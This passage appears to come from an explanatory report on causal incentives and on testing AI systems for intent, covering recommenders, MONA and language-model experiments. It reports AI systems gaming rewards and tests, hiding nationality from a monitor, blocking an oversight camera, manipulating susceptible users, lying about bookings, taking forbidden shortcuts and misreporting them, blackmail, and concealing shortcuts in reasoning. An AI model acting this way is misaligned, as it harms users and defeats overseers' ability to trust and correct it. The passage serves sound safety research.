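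The goal was accuracy in both conditions and the simulated users followed the same rules, so a diagram of one recommender and its users would be the same for both. To predict the difference, we would have to add the copying process to the diagram, because it selects networks after their users have changed. An incentive to influence users can therefore exist without the system seeking that influence, and an apparently harmless change to training can make the system start seeking it.

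A similar gap appears when people put incentives in a trained language model's instructions. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports tests of leading models on six tasks. Restating a model's existing objective made little difference to its behaviour, but incentives built into the structure of a bargaining task and a committee task had a clear effect.

### The recommender without the incentive

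Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reused the news simulation to test path-specific objectives. The networks still learned to predict clicks in the ordinary way, and every ten steps the training process copied the best ones over the worst. The researchers changed only the score that decided which networks to copy. They treated users' preferences as delicate and calculated the score in three ways:

- with the preferences that users had at the start
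- with the preferences they would have had after random recommendations
- with preferences in which each user type's favourite topic became slightly more popular at every step

They ran the simulation 100 times and measured the distance between users' starting and current preferences. All three scores had reduced this distance by the end of training, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. The paper plots the reduction but gives no percentage. The networks remained about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. Users' loyalty changed as much as before, which the designers wanted, because they considered it fair for a recommender to earn loyalty through good service.

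Removing credit for influence on preferences reduced that influence but did not change the influence on loyalty, which is evidence that the definition describes something real. The experiment also gives a rough way to separate sought from incidental control. The influence that disappeared with the incentive was sought by the selection process, and the influence that remained was incidental.

A recommender can still change users' preferences a lot after the incentive to do so is removed. In this simulation, even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more, whether or not they were rewarded for it, because they showed people the same topics more often.

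A path-specific objective therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people encounter influences from many directions. Stability is much harder to prove than instability, which a single example of harmful drift can establish. Carey regards stability as an open question for every application he discusses, including recommenders.

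### Penalizing change

If side effects alone could do serious harm, designers can instead penalize any change in the variable. An impact penalty gives the agent the objective

$$U - \lambda\,\delta(w, w'),$$

where $w$ is the variable's actual value, $w'$ is its value under some baseline, $\delta$ is the distance between them and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

A path-specific recommender still shows the outrage post, because the post gets 8 clicks even from people it has not polarized, while the calm post gets 6. If polarizing the user subtracts 3 from a post's score, the outrage post scores only 5, and the recommender shows the calm post instead.

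But the penalty also makes the recommender's objective depend on his opinion. If he became polarized after seeing the calm post, its value would fall from 6 to 3. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on his opinion, which a path-specific objective would have removed. Carey points out that an agent with an impact penalty will try to keep the penalized variable close to its baseline value.

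Whether that is desirable depends on the baseline. Suppose a televised debate is about to change the user's mind about a new bypass. The recommender can show the calm post, which gets 6 clicks and leaves him free to watch the debate, or a long, absorbing post, which gets 5 clicks and makes him miss it. The recommender receives a penalty of 3 if his final opinion differs from the baseline.

| | Clicks | Baseline: his opinion today | Baseline: his opinion after posts that persuade nobody | Path-specific objective |
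|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calm post, he watches** | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| **Absorbing post, he misses it** | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The recommender keeps him away from the debate if the baseline is his opinion today. It lets him watch if the baseline is the opinion he would have had after seeing inert posts, because he would have watched and changed his mind anyway. The path-specific recommender also lets him watch, but only because the calm post gets more clicks. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, since good arguments and evidence should be able to change people's minds.

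Carey recommends a path-specific objective when designers want to prevent deliberate manipulation but are content to let people's preferences develop freely otherwise. An impact penalty is better when designers know what value a variable should have and want to protect it from every cause of change. For example, they might want a recommender to suppress posts by extremists who are trying to radicalize its users, even though the recommender has no such aim. Penalties are also more practical because designers can use experiments to compare how a variable is distributed under two policies, instead of estimating what one person's opinion would have been.

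*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one limit on how far a system may shift a person's preferences in total, compared with a baseline policy, and another on each single shift. It treats preference change as natural and focuses mainly on large or rapid shifts caused by the system. A recommender could still seek influence that increased clicks, as long as it stayed within these limits.

### Rewarding one step at a time

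Unlike those two remedies, myopic training doesn't require designers to name the variables they want to protect, because it stops the agent from receiving credit for anything that happens after its current step. This can work for the recommender with sessions on Monday and Tuesday, which gave up 2 clicks on Monday because a polarized user would click more on Tuesday. If Tuesday's clicks don't count towards Monday's decision, the calm post is the better choice.

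A purely short-sighted agent would be bad at tasks that need planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore add an approval reward, in which an overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be later. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent maximizes

$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. Using a causal influence diagram, the researchers prove that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards. It does still have an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad action look promising.

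The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let later rewards affect how earlier steps were reinforced.

In the first task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning reward for valid tests and then for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did poorly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better code.

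In the second, a model rewrote loan applications without mentioning nationality and then made decisions from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. In one case, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of a Welsh applicant who was otherwise identical. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance dropped sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The same change made little difference to the MONA model, which performed about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

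The third task was a grid on which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirms that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA when the approval was perfect. When the approval came from a learned model, the agent got too little guidance to do the task reliably. The best version still never cheated in small pilot runs, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

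The overseer also has to judge a plan by how good it seems in advance. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions a separate, frozen model made after reading each summary. The agent again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, because approval now depended on the effects of its summary.

MONA does not prevent influence that is rewarded within a single step. The single-post recommender polarizes its user and collects the extra clicks in the same session, so ignoring later sessions would not change its choice. Designers have to make the steps short enough for an overseer to evaluate. They would also have to be careful how they choose between trained systems. The prisoner's dilemma results suggest that the incentive could return if a company trained several myopic recommenders and kept whichever got the most clicks over a month.

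The agent also performs worse, because it won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which experts at first thought was a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm. They developed it for future systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate.

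### Language models that learn from their users

Chatbots raise the same problem when developers train them on users' reactions. In the simulations of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), language models reliably learned to manipulate users to get better feedback. They learned to target vulnerable users even when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

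A model can game such feedback without planning ahead. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat model trained to attract "love" reactions, which users often give at the end of a conversation. The share of messages in which the model said "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn.

Making the training horizon longer does not solve this either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on whole conversations and finds that models exploit the reward in the same ways. In both cases, the exploitation depends on what the reward measures. *Position* (2026) argues that ratings of the next reply favour agreement and validation even when these are worse for the user in the long run.

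*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tests this on a preference model, which scores replies during training. The researchers generated several replies to each message with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the preference model sometimes favoured ones that could weaken users' control over their own lives, such as making a value judgement for someone instead of asking about their values. It had no strong preference for such replies, but the researchers conclude that training on momentary satisfaction may not be enough to reduce them. A myopic objective would give a chatbot no incentive to make a user dependent for the sake of later conversations, but it could still reward a reply that pleases the user now and makes them more dependent as a side effect.

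Researchers have also begun to use path-specific methods inside language models, although the best-developed example concerns the user's influence on the model. When a user disagrees with a model, the disagreement may contain evidence, but it also puts pressure on the model to give in. *Resist and Update* (2026) describes a method meant to block the effect of pressure but not of evidence, by fixing part of the model's internal state at a counterfactual value while it answers. Training a model to resist pressure also made it less responsive to evidence. Of the methods the researchers tested, only the path-specific one let the model resist pressure and still change its answer when the user gave it a good reason.

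## Game-playing agents and language models: testing trained systems for intent

An incentive analysis starts from the best possible policy for an objective. A trained system may fall short of that policy, or may have learned to pursue something other than its training objective. Researchers therefore have to test the trained system itself to find out what it is trying to achieve.

The definition of intent that Ward and colleagues apply to Bob and his garage compares expected utilities in the agent's own model of the world. Researchers rarely know the utilities or the model, so the paper also gives a behavioural definition, in which an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change its policy. If Bob would leave his garage alone once the insurer was certain to pay, we can infer, without knowing how much he values anything, that he burned it for the payout.

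### From behaviour to intent

The behavioural definition treats the agent as a policy oracle, a function $\Gamma$ that gives the policy the agent would adopt in each version of its environment. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a model of the actual environment and $\pi = \Gamma(\mathcal{M})$ the agent's policy there. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if that outcome belongs to a smallest set of outcomes and settings for which

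$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|W}}).$$

On the right-hand side, the variables in $\mathbf{Y}$ are certain to take the values they have under $\pi$, in the settings that $W$ specifies. The model does not need a utility node.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent behaviourally intends an outcome if and only if it subjectively intends it, under two assumptions:

- The agent is robustly optimal, meaning that its policy maximizes its expected utility under every intervention on the environment.
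- The agent keeps its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

The proof works because guaranteeing what a policy would have caused anyway doesn't change that policy's value. An optimal agent will therefore switch only if the guarantee has made some alternative at least as good, which is the condition for subjective intent. The assumption about ties covers cases like the loss of Bob's garage. If lightning were certain to destroy it, he would be indifferent between arson and doing nothing. The subjective definition counts this tie as intent, but his behaviour shows it only if he switches to doing nothing.

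Ward and colleagues' definition of intent assumes that a system acts optimally under every intervention, which no trained system does. A trained system could therefore change its behaviour out of confusion and still count as intending whatever outcome the researchers had guaranteed. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition can ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a utility maximizer.

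### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin, which is normally at the far right. Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on these levels and then moved the coin. The agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

Ward and colleagues use this experiment as a test of intent. Putting the coin directly in front of the agent practically guarantees that the agent will get it. The agent still ran to the end, so by the behavioural definition it had not been running there to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the same definition it did intend to get the coin.

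The training objective rewarded both agents for collecting the coin, so an incentive analysis would give the same answer for both. But in the standard levels, running to the end was also the best way to reach the coin, so training could not distinguish an agent pursuing the coin from one pursuing the end of the level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose two goals favour the same policies throughout training but very different ones elsewhere. If a training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal afterwards.

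Ward and colleagues say a complete test, which would guarantee every possible combination of outcomes, is infeasible. Guaranteeing the coin alone shows only that the coin does not fully explain why the agent runs to the end. An agent that wanted both the coin and the end of the level would also keep running. This agent is indifferent to coins elsewhere, so it probably did not want both.

### An ambulance and a banana

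A game agent can see that the coin has moved, but with a language model, researchers usually have to guarantee an outcome by adding a sentence to the prompt. Ward and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

In one conversation, a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the behavioural definition, this is evidence that GPT-4 gave its first answer in order to make the user seek help.

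In another experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed. If the user had suggested an apple, it kept hinting, so it was not trying to make the user say "apple". The researchers also tried telling GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first steered the user towards "monkey" and then, once the user had said it, towards "banana". We would expect this pattern if "monkey" were a means to "banana".

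These single-prompt illustrations do not measure how often GPT-4 behaved in these ways. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If a model gave each of two answers half the time, whatever the researchers guaranteed, a single pair of prompts would still produce different answers half the time.

### When the added sentence is a warning

One of the tests gave the wrong result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a text without mentioning that it contained dangerous instructions, and GPT-4 translated it. When the researchers added that the user already knew how to do what the text described, GPT-4 refused. Because its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the definition implied that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user something dangerous.

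The added sentence guaranteed the outcome, but it also revealed the text's purpose to GPT-4. Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognized the instructions until the user named their purpose, just as Louis did not recognize his uncle. In that case, it did not intend to teach the user anything dangerous. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have recognized the instructions from the start but given more weight to being harmless and less to being helpful once the user named the danger. In that case, it may have intended to instruct the user.

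On either interpretation, GPT-4 refused because of the warning, not because the user already had the knowledge. The refusal is therefore not good evidence for the verdict of intent, even if that verdict is correct. A control prompt could help by naming the purpose of the text without saying that the user already had the knowledge. If the model refused that prompt too, researchers could not attribute the original refusal to the guarantee that the user already had the knowledge.

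*Compared to What?* (2026) makes a more general version of this objection. Changing a fact in a prompt always changes the wording too, so researchers should check whether the effect is larger than that of a harmless rewording. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that harmless changes can have an effect. The researchers interrupted a model while it was reasoning about its next move in a grid game, and adding a neutral sentence to its reasoning changed the move it preferred in 9.6% of cases.

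*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a longer description of a hypothetical situation may also change what a model believes, or the model may treat it as an instruction to play a role. Either effect is hard to distinguish from a change in the behaviour that researchers wanted to study.

### Measuring reasons over many runs

Newer studies use larger samples and controlled comparisons. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service from running out of credits. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers varied the conditions and ran every combination three times, for 1,680 runs in total. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

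The conditions in the table each had 210 runs.

| Condition | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

Models almost never took a permitted shortcut once it had been made useless. If they had been taking it out of habit, or because they misunderstood the rules, they should have continued. This comparison is close to a test for intent, but it removes the shortcut's effect instead of guaranteeing the same effect by other means, so it more closely resembles Carey's subtractive intent. Models took the shortcut more often when the official procedure was blocked. In 74 of the 83 cases reviewed, they had tried the official procedure first.

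Results varied widely between models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. When the credits ran short and the official procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that usefulness partly explains the shortcuts, but they found no direct evidence that the models were planning strategically against their users.

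Some of what a model does while pursuing a goal can't be explained by its usefulness for reaching that goal. Arghal and colleagues found that their grid-navigating model performed well despite changes that left the task equally difficult, but that irrelevant cues resembling goals could influence its behavior.

A model may also pursue its goal half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities towards the goal in its prompt:

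$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{best score its abilities allow} - \text{random score}}.$$

Suppose a model has to choose two blocks to build the tallest possible tower, using an instrument that measures their heights imprecisely. Random choices give an average of 15 cm. Separate tests of the model's measuring show that it could average 18 cm, but its towers average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it achieves 2 cm of the possible 3 cm improvement over random choices. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

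The researchers tested eight models, all since superseded, on four kinds of block-building task. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling one of the models to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

The behavioural definition assumes that an agent is robustly optimal, and a model that doesn't fully use its abilities to pursue a goal is not. Such a model might carry on as before after researchers guarantee an outcome simply because it doesn't search for a better plan, and the test would then miss a real intention. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model that has learned to finish quickly could get a low score while pursuing speed very effectively.

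*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead proposes an intention quotient, a score between 0 and 1 for how close an agent's policy is to achieving or avoiding a particular outcome. Unlike a yes-or-no definition, this score can express uncertainty. But if we calculated it only for Bob's actual situation, he would score as highly for destroying Alice's car as for collecting the insurance, because burning the garage is the best way to do both. To distinguish the two outcomes, we would still need to see what he does when one of them is guaranteed.

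### Manipulating only the susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* varied the user instead of the outcome. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users told the model, acting as a therapy chatbot, that they wanted to do something harmful. Susceptible users gave better ratings if it encouraged them, while the others preferred sound advice.

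The model learned to encourage the susceptible users, even when they were rare, and to advise the others properly. The researchers then gave it two almost identical users, one whose description suggested that he was easily led and one who seemed independent. It again encouraged the first and advised the second properly. The model did not need to be told outright that a user was gullible, since it could also learn to use other clues. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

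The model gave harmful encouragement where it would earn a better rating. It had therefore learned to respond to users' susceptibility, and the encouragement was not a side effect of a generally agreeable manner. To test for intent, researchers would also have to guarantee the good rating and check whether the encouragement stopped.

Another experiment came closer to showing what the manipulation was for. A booking assistant learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, because users gave bad ratings when it admitted the error. The researchers then used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to discourage users from booking at all. Similarly, Philippa Foot's judge would have to find another way to kill an innocent man if the hanging failed. But the assistant found its new method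 through further training, so the result is better evidence of what training selected for than of a plan in the model.

### What the agent believes

Researchers run behavioural tests in the actual world, but an agent's intent depends on its own model of that world. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt offered a way to connect the two in 2024, when they proved that an agent must have learned the causal relationships in its environment if it performs well under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. Ward and colleagues cite this result to support treating GPT-4 as if it had an approximately correct causal model.

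An agent that acted optimally under every intervention would not make Louis's mistake about the pedestrian. The theorem about behavioural intent therefore applies only to agents that understand their situation. GPT-4 may have misunderstood the translation, so the theorem may not apply to it.

Another limit, which Friedl and colleagues point out, is that Richens and Everitt assume the agent's utility function is given. If we know neither the agent's beliefs nor its goals, the same behaviour may fit several combinations of the two. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin might have wanted to reach the end of the level, or it might have wanted the coin and wrongly believed that the real one was always at the end.

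We could ask the agent, but we would need to know that it answered honestly. Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to study whether training can ensure this. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives what the agent considers most probable. An evaluator rewards answers that seem correct, so the agent may learn to predict what the evaluator will accept. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator.

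They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator, because this earns the most reward. They also prove that if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training may produce either an honest agent or an evaluation simulator.

Suppose an engineer correctly labels 1,000 simple programs as working or faulty, and an agent learns to predict the labels. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator would both get all 1,000 right. They would differ only on a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data contains no such program.

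The proof covers training methods that do not distinguish between agents that perform equally well. It does not show that dishonesty is likely, or that inspecting the agent's internals would fail to detect it. It also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which may be optimistic.

Examining a model's internal activity has its own difficulties. Okcu and colleagues trained classifiers to read from this activity a language model's position in a grid and whether it had the key. They also used 3,194 of its moves to estimate how much it valued each square. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given the model's apparent beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but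 walked into it anyway.

So a model can have information without acting on it, and a belief that researchers find inside a model may play no part in its reasons for acting. The size of this gap is less certain, because some of the apparent inconsistency may come from errors in the estimated values. Those values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among four directions would be right 25% of the time.

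### Counterfactuals that nobody can observe

Even if we knew everything an agent had learned, we might not be able to tell what it intends. Carey notes that no experiment can observe the hypothetical clicks in his redesigned recommender without further assumptions. The formal test for intent has a similar problem, because it combines one decision with the outcomes of a different one.

Suppose a recommender can show a cookery video or a gardening video, and half of its users return the next day after either one. Each return is worth 10, and the cookery video also gets 2 extra clicks. The cookery video is therefore worth 5 + 2 = 7 and the gardening video 5, so the recommender shows the cookery video. Two explanations fit these facts:

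| Who returns | Value of the gardening video if those whom the cookery video brings back return anyway | Does the recommender intend them to return? |
|---|---|---|
| The same half of users after either video | 5 | No |
| One half only after cookery, the other half only after gardening | 10 | Yes |

In the second row, the guarantee brings back one half of the users and the gardening video brings back the other, which makes it worth more than 7. Nobody can show the same user each video on the same day and compare the results, so no experiment could establish which row is correct, and the recommender could not learn it from its own data. Ward and colleagues' definition still gives different verdicts for the two rows.

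Simulations partly avoid the problem. A researcher can replay a level of CoinRun with the same random numbers and see what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A researcher can do the same with a simulated user, but not with a real one.

### What a model writes about its reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning may not reveal their intentions. When the researchers who trained the therapy chatbot asked it to reason first, it sometimes wrote that it should manipulate users, almost always claiming that this was for their own good. They note that this would be evidence of intent in Ward and colleagues' sense if it showed how the model reached its answer. But the model consistently justified whatever training had rewarded, even if it had to misread the conversation, which the researchers call motivated reasoning.

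Written reasoning influences what models do. In the grid game, Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. When the model was less than 70% confident in the move it would eventually make, it always switched. Even at 95% confidence or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. However, in 99.87% of the 753 decisions where the model announced its move in writing, its preference had settled before the announcement. A reason that appears next to the announcement may therefore have come too late to affect the choice.

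Researchers can test whether a stated reason affects a model's behavior by changing that reason and letting the model continue. *Thought Branches* (2025) did this in a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail. Replacing some kinds of sentence with alternatives the model generated greatly reduced the blackmail, but replacing sentences about self-preservation had little effect. A reader of the original reasoning could easily have concluded that the model was acting to preserve itself.

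A model's final report can be misleading too. In one run of *Instrumental Choices*, a Gemini model took credits without permission and reported a "finance-approved credit transfer". In 78 of the 83 cases the researchers reviewed, however, the model's own words linked the shortcut to completing its task. Stated reasons are more convincing when a separate test of behaviour supports them, as the finding that models rarely took useless shortcuts does here.

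A model's written reasoning becomes less reliable if developers train the model on it. Google describes an accidental example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have overestimated how much the model's behaviour had improved.
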